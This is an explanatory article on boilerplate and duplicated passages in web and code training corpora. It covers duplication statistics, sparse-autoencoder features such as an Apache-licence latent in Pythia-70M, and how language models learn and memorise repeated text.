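# Boilerplate and duplicated text in training data, and the features language models learn from it

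## Training text, repeated passages and learned features

Boilerplate is standard text that recurs with little or no change across many documents, such as a cookie notice, a page footer or the licence at the top of a program. Language models learn by predicting text, and the web pages and code in their training data contain some of these passages thousands or millions of times. Models can often recite passages repeated this many times. Researchers also find components inside these models that respond to one such passage and to little else.

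The header for the Apache software licence is a typical case of boilerplate. The instructions in the *Apache License, Version 2.0* include a short "boilerplate declaration" for programmers to attach to their files. The programmer fills in a year and the copyright owner's name, wraps the text in the programming language's comment marks and leaves the rest unchanged, from "Licensed under the Apache License, Version 2.0" to the disclaimer of warranties. Strictly speaking, the header is templated text, a fixed frame whose copies differ only in what fills a few slots. The Apache Software Foundation recommends a header for every original source document, including documentation, so a project with a thousand files can hold a thousand near-identical copies.

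A component of EleutherAI's small language model *Pythia-70M* appears to respond to the Apache licence. The model card describes an English-language model, also released under that licence. Interpretability researchers have broken the model's internal activity down into long lists of candidate components, and the public website Neuronpedia gives each one a page. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled number 25173 of the 32,768 from the third layer "references to the Apache License". This component is active on 0.050% of tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads), or about one in 2,000. The label is hard to check because the page shows no example texts, and the tokens that the component makes more likely are mostly fragments of characters, with "Materials" among them. Other licence components on Neuronpedia look more convincing, such as one that makes "hereby" and "Permission"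 more likely.

This version of Pythia-70M was trained on a deduplicated copy of The Pile, a public text corpus from 2020 that includes much code from GitHub. Deduplication means finding repeated documents or passages in a corpus and removing some or all of the copies. Deduplication that works on whole documents can leave the same header in two different programs, because the programs as a whole are not duplicates.

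### From a web page to a weight update

A web corpus starts with a crawler that follows links from page to page and saves their HTML, which includes menus, banners and footers as well as the main text. An extraction program strips the markup and tries to keep the main text. Filters then discard pages that are in the wrong language or of poor quality, and some corpus builders also remove duplicates. Code needs no extraction, so a file from a repository can be added unchanged, including its header. Finally, a tokeniser splits everything into tokens, and the builders join the documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length.

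The model trains on whatever extraction and deduplication miss. *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 paper on an open multilingual model, checks for memorised text by giving the model the first half of documents from the final part of its training data and comparing its continuation with the real second half. The two differed on average, but the exceptions included English and French documents from FineWeb, a large public web corpus that had not been deduplicated as a whole. In those documents, the model reproduced boilerplate such as HTML headers word for word, while the content around it covered a different topic from the original. This is evidence about boilerplate itself, but it comes from reading the flagged documents and doesn't show how often the model reproduces boilerplate.

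The training task is the same for every kind of text. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, and training lowers the average:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

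Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. The loss on a token is zero if the model assigned the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 nats (one bit) if it assigned one half, and 4.6 nats if it assigned one in a hundred.

After each batch of text the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step the other way:

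$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. (Optimisers in practical use rescale these steps, but the principle holds.) Every token in the batch has the same weight in the average, whether it comes from a novel or a licence. So a passage with a repeat count of $R$, meaning that the model sees it $R$ times in training, pushes on the weights $R$ times. Suppose that a header runs to 130 tokens and that the model loses 3 nats on each. Learning the header by heart then saves up to 390 nats every time it comes up. The push weakens as learning proceeds, because the gradient at the output for the correct token is $p - 1$, which shrinks towards zero as the probability $p$ approaches one.

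### Features and superposition

As a model processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations. In Pythia-70M, the list that passes from layer to layer has 512 entries, so the model's state at each token can be pictured as a point in a 512-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word representations in which "gender" and "royalty" correspond to directions, so that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to "queen". If two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. This definition of a feature is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without committing to any, but the one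 they had in mind as they wrote was a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper also uses a small example to show how next-token loss can favour such mixtures. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron switches on for the first context only, the model predicts that token perfectly but gives the correct token a probability of one third in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If it switches on for two contexts, the model gives the correct token a probability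 of one half in every context, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

A second cause of mixing is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

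Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at −0.81 on the two directions further away. A ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset added before it removes the 0.31 readings. Errors arise only when several features are present together. If two independent features each occur on one token in a hundred, they coincide on one in ten thousand. Rare features can therefore be stored with little interference, and a particular licence header is a rare feature because it is absent from nearly all text.

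### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition leaves researchers with a vector of 512 numbers and no list of the directions that went into it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the list by rewriting activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent, a candidate for a feature, and number 25173 above is one. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into latent activations $\mathbf{f}$, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

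$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together so as to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big)$$

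The vector $\mathbf{x}$ has $n$ entries and $\mathbf{f}$ has $m$, where $m is usually much larger than $n$. The encoder's weight matrix $W_e$ is $m \times n$, and the decoder's weight matrix $W_d$ is $n \times m$. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one latent and is fixed at length 1. The vectors $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets. $X$ is the set of activation vectors in the training data, and $|X|$ is the number of vectors in it.

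The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, where $\lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the latent activations, which are never negative, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. (In their implementation, Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector, which only changes the scale of $\lambda$.) The penalty is essential because, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains, an encoder with more outputs than inputs could otherwise just memorise its input. The length of the decoder's columns is fixed because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid most of the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column to match.

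*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same recipe of reconstruction plus penalty, although newer designs exist. The dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. The public Pythia-70M dictionary in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) has 32,768 latents, 64 for each of the 512 dimensions. Its two weight matrices hold about 34 million numbers, nearly half as many as the whole model.

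In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries to estimate how much superposition Pythia-70M contains. They took each latent's share of the total activation, computed the Shannon entropy $H$ of those shares and used $e^H$ as the number of effective features. In one early layer, 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes. The paper's text gives the effective number as 5,600 and a figure caption gives 10,000, both more than ten times the number of dimensions. The measure gives little weight to rare latents, so one that responds only to a licence barely changes the total.

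### What makes a feature spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal but arises by chance or because a third variable drives both quantities. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious" and found very few who relied on the causal definition. Most judged a correlation by its relevance to the task, whether it held on new data, whether a human would use it, or the harm it did.

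The usual examples of spurious correlations come from classifiers. Photographs tend to show cows on grass and camels on sand, so an image classifier may learn the background and mistake a cow in the desert for a camel. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model trained to minimise average error will rely on an incidental attribute if that attribute is easy to learn and correlates with the label in the training set. The model then makes mistakes where the correlation fails. In a text example from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data. On balanced data, the resulting classifier identified profession with 61.9% accuracy, while its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. After a person picked out the task-irrelevant latents and the researchers disabled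 them, accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the answers matched gender 54.0% of the time, close to chance.

The first line of the Apache licence header predicts the second even in files the model has never seen, so a feature that tracks the header still gives correct predictions after training. But the feature is narrow. As a working definition, a spurious feature tracks a particular repeated string and helps little in predicting other text, while a generalising feature responds to a property shared by many different examples and helps predict new ones. The term "spurious" is open to dispute, since such a feature predicts its own string correctly.

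Both parts of the definition need evidence. A latent labeled "references to the Apache License" might be active only on the header, or it might also be active when people discuss open-source licensing in their own words, in which case it would not be spurious. Bricken and colleagues describe a way to test the second part. They subtract one latent's contribution from the model's activations, run the rest of the model and record how the probability of each following token changes. If the loss rises on copies of the header and does not change on other text, the latent fits the definition.

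### What to remove and what to trust

People who build training corpora have to decide how much duplicated text to remove. Removing every licence header would be a mistake for a coding model, since programmers need headers and the model would have no examples to learn from. Keeping every copy uses compute on text that the model may already predict almost perfectly. How many copies to keep depends on how much the extra ones harm the rest of what the model learns. Controlled experiments on this have mostly used repeated copies of ordinary documents, so applying their results to boilerplate is an inference.

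People who study trained models also have to decide how far to trust a feature once they have found it. The dictionary only approximates the model's activations. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues report that their reconstructions miss between 1% and 15% of the variance. Small errors of this kind can affect the model's output a good deal. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's copies raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47 nats per token.

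The penalty also shapes what the dictionary contains. Suppose a header always activates two general features together, one for legal language and one for code comments, each at strength 1 and at right angles to the other. Using two separate latents would give a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them reproduces the same vector at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. An autoencoder can therefore reduce its penalty by giving a common combination its own latent, even if the model never treats the combination as a unit. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics. They said the penalty might be responsible, but thought the model itself probably has dedicated features for some combinations, because a dedicated feature allows sharper predictions than the sum of two general ones.

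The number of features can also depend on dictionary size. On an artificial task with a known structure, Bereska and colleagues found that under a weak penalty the number kept growing with the dictionary, as the autoencoder split single features into finer pieces. Some latents reflect nothing in the model. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of extremely rare latents, which they attributed to the training of the autoencoder. In one dictionary, these were active on roughly one token in ten million, thousands of times less often than the Apache latent.

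*Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, distinguishes a feature from a concept, which is a description in words. GPT-4o mini proposed the concept "references to the Apache License" for latent 25173. This description could be wrong even if the latent corresponds to something real in the model. One could test it by running the model on Apache headers, other licences and ordinary prose about software, and checking where the latent is active.

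## What repeats in web and code corpora, and how often

Some of the repetition in a training corpus is already in the source material, because programmers copy files and websites put the same footer on every page. The rest comes from the collection process, in which a crawler may save the same page many times and an extraction program may keep a page's cookie notice but lose the article.

### Where the repeated text comes from

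Licence headers are common in training code. In *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024) examined 171 million comments from the tops of files in datasets used to train language models. Sixteen million of them, about 9%, contained a strong copyleft licence, which requires derived programs to be open source too. Another 11 million discouraged copying without naming a licence. These counts leave out permissive licences such as Apache and MIT, so the share of files that open with licence text is presumably higher.

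Licences also vary more than their standard wording suggests. Zacchiroli (2022) gathered 6.5 million unique licence files from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, for *A Large-scale Dataset of (Open Source) License Text Variants*. Exact comparison counts two MIT licences with different copyright holders as different texts, so it understates how often the wording recurs.

Programmers also copy whole files and repositories. A fork is a copy of a repository that someone makes in order to change it, and the files they don't change stay identical to the originals. A dataset may therefore list a file under a project other than the one where it originated. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked up files from The Stack v2, a large code dataset, in an index of nearly all public repositories and used commit dates to find where each file first appeared.

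For *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten corpora for identical documents. In the first version of The Stack, they found 43 copies of WechatAuthSDK.h, a file from a toolkit for connecting apps to WeChat, each with its copyright notice. Software also generates repetitive files. The most common document in The Pile, with 3,775 copies, is a few lines of JSON that list Apple's programming tool Xcode as the author. Both corpora also contain many metadata files from the Unity game engine, each about 20 tokens long. These are near-duplicates rather than exact copies because each has its own identifier and timestamp.

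On the web, notices and menus sometimes replace the page they belong to. The five most common documents in OSCAR, a corpus of web pages, are all of this kind:

| Text of the whole document | Copies in OSCAR |
|---|---|
| Notice that users must register to log in | 1,790,064 |
| "JavaScript is disabled" | 989,919 |
| "Privacy & Cookies" notice | 854,143 |
| A second JavaScript notice | 786,678 |
| Forum help text about registration | 673,136 |

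Together they make up 5.1 million documents, or 1.2% of the corpus. Elazar and colleagues point out that many of the most common duplicates were automatic replies that blocked the crawler, so there was no article to extract. Extraction also goes wrong in newer web corpora such as ClimbMix. The largest group of identical ClimbMix documents listed in *CMASS* (2026) is a "Fingerprint" panel from Elsevier's Pure research portal with an empty title field. Other large groups include navigation headers and single-word pages.

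Pages generated from templates are harder to spot because no two are quite the same. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that much of the near-duplicate text in C4, a cleaned web corpus, was computer-generated and differed only in dates or the names of places, businesses and products. Two pages, for example, offer parking in almost the same words, one near the restaurant Pop Tacos and the other near Il Sole. Another two sell flights, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. All 4,883 pages from one website, hairtechkearney.com, had near-duplicates. Elazar and colleagues found more templated pages in C4 by plotting document lengths. Certain lengths were far more common than expected, partly because of a reverse phone directory with a page for each number.

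Spam can fill a large part of a corpus for a smaller language. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak part of the multilingual web corpus FineWeb2, reports a single content farm spread over 2,851 hosts. The farm supplies 1.4 million documents, 5.32% of the total. Its pages average 1,011 words, against 438 for the corpus, so it supplies 12.3% of all the words. These percentages measure one source's share, not a duplication rate, since pages from a content farm need not be copies of each other.

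News sites republish each other's stories. Lee and colleagues describe two copies of an article that are identical except that one begins "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other "(AP)". Republished stories are ordinary prose, not boilerplate, but a duplicate count includes both.

Repeated crawls add more copies. In OSCAR, 6 million documents, or 1.4%, share a web address with another document, and one tag page from a news site appears 2,184 times. The pattern looks partly artificial, because after the two most common addresses, the next 234 appear exactly 100 times each. Documents with the same address don't always have identical text, since a page can change between visits.

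Unfinished pages contribute placeholder text, such as "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use to fill a layout before the real text arrives. Lee and colleagues report that C4's builders removed placeholder text. RedPajama, a 2023 corpus, includes placeholder pages for former pupils of various secondary schools, each with a different name.

### Duplication rates

A duplication rate means little without its unit and matching rule. Elazar and colleagues counted documents whose text was identical. Lee and colleagues made two other measurements. For near-duplicates, they required two documents to score above 0.8 on edit similarity, which is based on how many tokens one would have to change to turn one document into the other, and above 0.8 on Jaccard similarity:

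$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of five-word sequences in the two documents. The other measurement ignored document boundaries and counted every token in a passage of at least 50 tokens that appears verbatim elsewhere.

| Corpus | Contents | Identical documents (Elazar and colleagues) | Near-duplicate documents (Lee and colleagues) | Tokens in repeated passages (Lee and colleagues) |
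|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 0% | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | News articles | – | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | Single sentences from news | – | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (English) | Wikipedia | – | 0.39% | 2.76% |
| mC4 (English) | Web pages | 0.001% | – | – |
| OSCAR | Web pages | 38% | – | – |
| RedPajama | Mixed | 49% | – | – |
| The Pile | Mixed | 66% | – | – |
| The Stack | Code | 0.1% | – | – |

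(A dash means that the paper did not measure the corpus in that way.)

C4 has no identical documents because its builders removed them. Its near-duplicate rate is slightly uncertain. Lee and colleagues report 3.04%, but their table of dataset sizes lists 364.87 million documents before near-duplicate removal and 350.48 million after, a fall of 3.9%.

Little of The Pile's 66% is boilerplate. Its builders deliberately included some sources more than once, such as Wikipedia three times, and a repeated document has on average only 2.1 copies, compared with 8.3 in OSCAR. The percentages for both corpora also count every copy, including the one a curator would keep. Without that copy, the surplus is 35% of documents in The Pile and 34% in OSCAR.

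The choice of deduplication software affects the overall duplicate rate less than it affects counts of how many copies a particular text has. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes an Armenian corpus of 5.82 million documents in which the builders marked 22.4% for removal as near-duplicates, using five-word sequences and a similarity threshold of 0.72. A second program, which compared 30-character sequences, marked 23.5%. On a sample of 100,000 documents, the programs gave the same result for 99.2% of individual documents, but the second reproduced only 71.9% of the first one's groups exactly. A single whitespace byte can also split a group, as in ClimbMix, where it is the only difference between two of the twenty largest groups.

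The available counts for code do not measure how often a file recurs within a dataset. Katzy and colleagues found that 38 million of the 514 million files they checked, about 7%, were exact copies of files in a copyleft collection they had built. This figure measures overlap between datasets. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted 583 million unique files in the full version of The Stack v2 that they examined and 87 million in its most heavily deduplicated version. The difference also reflects the smaller version's restriction to 17 programming languages and its further quality filters.

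Most of the corpora in the table are no longer used to train new models. LM1B dates from 2013, RealNews from 2019, and C4 and Wiki-40B from about 2020. RedPajama was a 2023 attempt to reproduce the training data of the first LLaMA model. Katzy and colleagues report that the Pile became unavailable for download after a takedown request over its collection of copyrighted books, but it still matters for interpretability because the Pythia models were trained on it. The Stack v2 has replaced the first Stack, which *The Stack* (2022) describes as over three times the size of the next-largest released code dataset.

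Current web corpora include FineWeb and its relatives, DCLM and ClimbMix, and the percentages measured on older corpora do not apply to them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, note that DCLM's pipeline looks for repeated paragraphs as well as repeated documents, whereas FineWeb's standard version compares documents only within each snapshot of the web. A page that appears in two snapshots can therefore stay in FineWeb twice. The measurements for current corpora cover only parts of each corpus. For instance, *CMASS* finds that 19.68% of ClimbMix documents shorter than 32 tokens have an exact duplicate, but one would expect duplicates to be most common among very short documents.

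### Few duplicate documents, many duplicate passages

In three of the four corpora that Lee and colleagues studied, the share of repeated tokens is higher than the share of near-duplicate documents. A licence header shows how this comes about. Take two programs of 1,000 tokens each that share a 130-token header and nothing else, and treat each token as a word. Each program contains 996 five-token sequences, of which 126 lie inside the header. The Jaccard similarity is

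$$J = \frac{126}{996 + 996 - 126} \approx 0.07$$

which is nowhere near 0.8. A corpus of a million such programs would have no near-duplicate documents, yet 13% of its tokens would be in repeated passages.

Very short files reverse the result. If each program had only 15 tokens of its own code below the header, the similarity would be 126/156, or 0.81, and the rule would treat them as near-duplicates even if that code had nothing in common. Short documents also explain why LM1B has more near-duplicate documents than repeated tokens. Ninety percent of its documents are shorter than 50 tokens, so they cannot contain a 50-token match.

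Wang and colleagues at Tencent measured the repetition that remains after document-level deduplication. They removed near-duplicate documents from a whole pretraining corpus, cut the rest into lines or sentences, and counted how often each piece occurred. They replaced numbers with a standard symbol, so that two notices that differ only in their dates count as the same text.

| Times the piece occurs | Share of text, by line | Share of text, by sentence |
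|---|---|---|
| Once | 54.2% | 42.9% |
| 2 to 4 | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 to 20 | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| More than 20 | 11.1% | 16.7% |

Nearly half the lines, counting every occurrence, appeared more than once in a corpus with few near-duplicate documents left. This figure isn't comparable to the much lower 7.18% for C4, because a line or sentence can be much shorter than 50 tokens and the count includes titles and stock phrases that people write independently.

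The researchers also read samples from each frequency range. The most frequent pieces were mainly page templates, navigation, advertisements, and copyright and licence statements. The rarer repeats were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and text shared between versions of a document. This is direct evidence about boilerplate, but it comes from samples the researchers chose as representative, not from a count of each type.

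### A few strings with very many copies

Duplicate counts are extremely uneven. Most of the near-duplicate groups that Lee and colleagues found in C4 were pairs (1.8 million), but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members, and one had 250,933.

One 61-word passage occurs 61,036 times in C4's training set, in about one document in 6,000. It gives advice on wedding design and includes the words "follow the current trends in the field of that make you more inspired". A word seems to be missing after "field of", as if a program had left a slot empty. C4's builders removed repeated paragraphs, but this passage survived, presumably because the paragraphs around it differed. A notice from wallpaper websites occurs 40,340 times, an instruction for sending in repairs 5,900 times, a request to report copyright violations in images 48 times, and some other repeated passages only five times.

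The 61,036 copies of the wedding passage, the top entry on this list, come to about 3.7 million words, less than 0.01% of C4. A string can therefore repeat tens of thousands of times and hardly affect a corpus's duplication rate.

Before cleaning, the counts are higher still. *The Pile* (2021) reports 40 billion different 13-token sequences in Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many corpora start. The thousand most common each occurred between 20,000 and 11 million times. The most frequent of these were rows of dashes, asterisks and exclamation marks used as decoration. Standard wording from forum software occurred around 180,000 times.

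Duplication in scanned books is skewed in the same way, although no crawler collected the books. *Institutional Books* (2026) reports about 51 million groups of duplicate paragraphs, with an average of 2.42 copies per group. About 7.1 million groups had three copies and 2.1 million had four. Only 85 had more than 1,000, and these were mostly badly scanned tables or boilerplate that earlier cleaning had missed, including text from back covers.

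An average repeat count is therefore a poor guide to how often boilerplate repeats. The typical duplicate has two or three copies and may be ordinary prose, while a common login notice or licence header can have thousands or millions. This difference affects what models memorise. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplicating C4 reduced memorisation of passages with up to about 100 copies but did not help with more frequent ones. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) found that licence information was among the material code models were most likely to memorise.

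## How repeated passages are learned during training

Every copy of a passage shifts the weights in much the same direction, so a model should learn the most frequent passages first. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory of training on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*.

### Frequency and the order of learning

The theory treats a language model's knowledge as a long list of separate facts and skills, which Michaud and colleagues call quanta. One quantum might be the skill of continuing a numbered list. The model either has a quantum or lacks it, and the list runs from the quantum that text needs most often to the one it needs least often. Quantum number $k$ helps to predict a randomly chosen token with probability

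$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

A training set of $D$ tokens contains about $Dp_k$ tokens on which quantum $k$ is useful. Suppose that the model needs $\tau$ such tokens to learn any quantum. It then learns every quantum up to number $n$, where

$$D\,p_n = \tau, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

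Let the loss be $a$ on tokens whose quantum the model has and $b$ on tokens whose quantum it lacks. The average loss exceeds $a$ by

$$L - a = (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha} \;\propto\; D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

This is a power law, the kind of smooth curve researchers see when they train on more data, although a model learns each quantum all at once. The average loss of Pythia models of different sizes suggests that $\alpha$ is about 0.083. At that value, learning twice as many quanta takes 2.1 times as much data and reduces the excess loss by less than 6%. Each later quantum takes more data to learn and reduces the loss by less.

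Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 tasks, whose frequencies followed the power law with $\alpha$ set to 0.4. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, and it dropped sooner on more common tasks. The theory predicts that a task ten times as rare should take ten times as long to learn, but in the experiment it took about 6.5 times as long.

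Real text fits the theory less well. For most tokens that Michaud and colleagues inspected, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of just once, which suggests that a typical prediction depends on several quanta or that learning doesn't happen in discrete pieces. They say the assumption of discrete pieces is probably their riskiest. They also assume the quanta are independent, although some skills presumably build on others.

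### Looking for the pieces in a language model

To find quanta in a real model, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by the gradient of the model's loss on each one. If a model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers computed gradients for Pythia-70M on 10,000 tokens from The Pile's test set, then sorted the tokens into 400 clusters by the angles between the gradients. They used only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability above 90%, and excluded tokens the model could have copied from earlier in the same text.

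Many clusters had a clear theme, such as the comma after the day of the month or the next number in a sequence. The cluster sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, close to the −1.08 that the theory predicts. This agreement is weak support for the theory because the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2.

Michaud and colleagues print only one example from a licence text, the GNU General Public License (GPL) notice of a program called creddump. It belongs to a cluster about line breaks in text with a limited line length, and the other printed examples in that cluster are a court opinion and instructions for a graphing calculator. The gradient from the licence at the line break therefore resembled gradients from unrelated texts, which suggests a general skill rather than a memorised licence. None of the printed clusters is about licences, but they are only a handful of the 400, so one of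 the others may be.

A result from a second model, TinyStories-33M, is closer to boilerplate. This small model was trained on short children's stories, many of which begin with the same words. When Michaud and colleagues applied their method to it, one of the 400 clusters consisted of predictions of "time" after "Once upon a". This stock phrase is far shorter than a licence header, but the cluster shows that the method can isolate the prediction of one repeated string.

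### What each further copy is worth

Michaud and colleagues also recorded the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of The Pile. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but they added little to the average loss, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. The researchers did not sort the tokens by type of text, but the tokens in a memorised licence header would have near-zero losses.

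A further copy then teaches the model little. For illustration, if a 150-token header occurs a million times in a training run of 300 billion tokens, about the length of Pythia's, the copies amount to 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the data. With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the run takes about 143,000 steps, so the model sees an average of seven copies per step.

Suppose also that the loss on the header starts at 3 nats per token and falls to 0.01 nats by the time the model has seen 10,000 copies, at about step 1,430, or 1% of the way through the run. Learning the header reduces the loss per copy by almost 450 nats, to 1.5 nats. The remaining 990,000 copies fill 148.5 million tokens, but their gradients are close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from them.

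The wasted computation is small for a single header, at about 0.05% of the run. It could add up across a corpus, since lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1% of the text that Wang and colleagues measured. (Whether the extra copies also harm the model's performance on other text is a separate question.)

The calculation assumes that all the copies are identical and that the model keeps what it has learned. Neither assumption is quite right.

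### Memorisation and the number of copies

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* measures how verbatim recall changes with how often a passage is repeated. The researchers drew passages of 50 to 500 tokens from The Pile and grouped them by how often they occurred, with 1,000 passages of each length in each group. They gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and let it continue by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. They counted a passage as memorised if the model produced the last 50 tokens exactly.

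For passages with between 2 and 900 copies, the memorised share rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Going from 10 copies to 20 therefore raised it by about as much as going from 400 to 800. As in the calculation above, each extra copy added less than the one before, but the decline was more gradual. This trend must eventually level off because the share cannot exceed 100%.

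Some passages are so predictable that a model could complete them without having seen them. To check, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different set of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, trained on The Pile, completed 40%, so most of its correct completions came from memorization.

Boilerplate was among the easiest text to recall. Four models, ranging from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all reproduced 50 tokens of the Apache header, a GPL notice and a website's cookie notice. The researchers selected these examples, so they show that even a small model can memorise boilerplate, but not how often it does.

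How easily a model recalls a passage depends on more than the number of copies in its training data. The T5 models, which learn by filling in missing words, recalled passages with 138 to 158 copies more easily than passages with 159 to 196. Many passages in the less-repeated group were mostly blank space.

### Apache headers that the model almost reproduced

The same paper lists passages that the 6-billion-parameter model failed to reproduce despite thousands of copies in The Pile. Two of them are Apache licence headers, which occur 5,526 and 4,323 times. The failure is surprising because a much smaller model can reproduce the licence.

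In both failures, the model's words were correct, and its output differed from the original only in comment marks and line breaks. In the first header, where each line starts with "//", the web address comes directly on the next line, but the model inserted an empty comment line before it. In the second, which uses "#", the original breaks the line after "WITHOUT", and the model broke it one word earlier.

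The model probably produced a more common layout. It broke the line in the second header at the same place as in the Apache header that all four models reproduced. The paper doesn't count the copies of each layout, so this is an inference. Suppose, for example, that 50,000 headers break the line before "WITHOUT" and 5,000 break it after, and that the text up to that point is identical. A model that has learned both layouts perfectly gives the rarer one a probability of one in eleven. Greedy decoding always picks the common layout, so the model fails the test on all 5,000 copies of the rarer one.

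A model can't bring its loss to zero at a fork where the text may continue in either a common layout or a rare one. The loss there is about 0.1 nats for the common layout and 2.4 nats for the rare one, or 0.3 nats on average, however many copies the model sees. The loss also stays above zero on the year and the owner's name in a header. Nearly all the remaining loss in templated text comes from a few such places.

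Exact matching against the expected continuation misses much memorised text. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared word for word somewhere in the training data. The gap was widest for passages with 2,200 copies, at 28.4 percentage points.

Variants also distort the repeat count. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 10% of the sequences that occur exactly 32 times in The Pile also have more than 32 near-duplicates. The true number is probably higher, because the search for near-duplicates covered only sequences that were themselves repeated. If near-duplicates help a model memorise a passage, the curve of memorisation against exact copies overstates the effect of those copies. This error is especially likely for licence headers, which appear with many different comment styles and owners.

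### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

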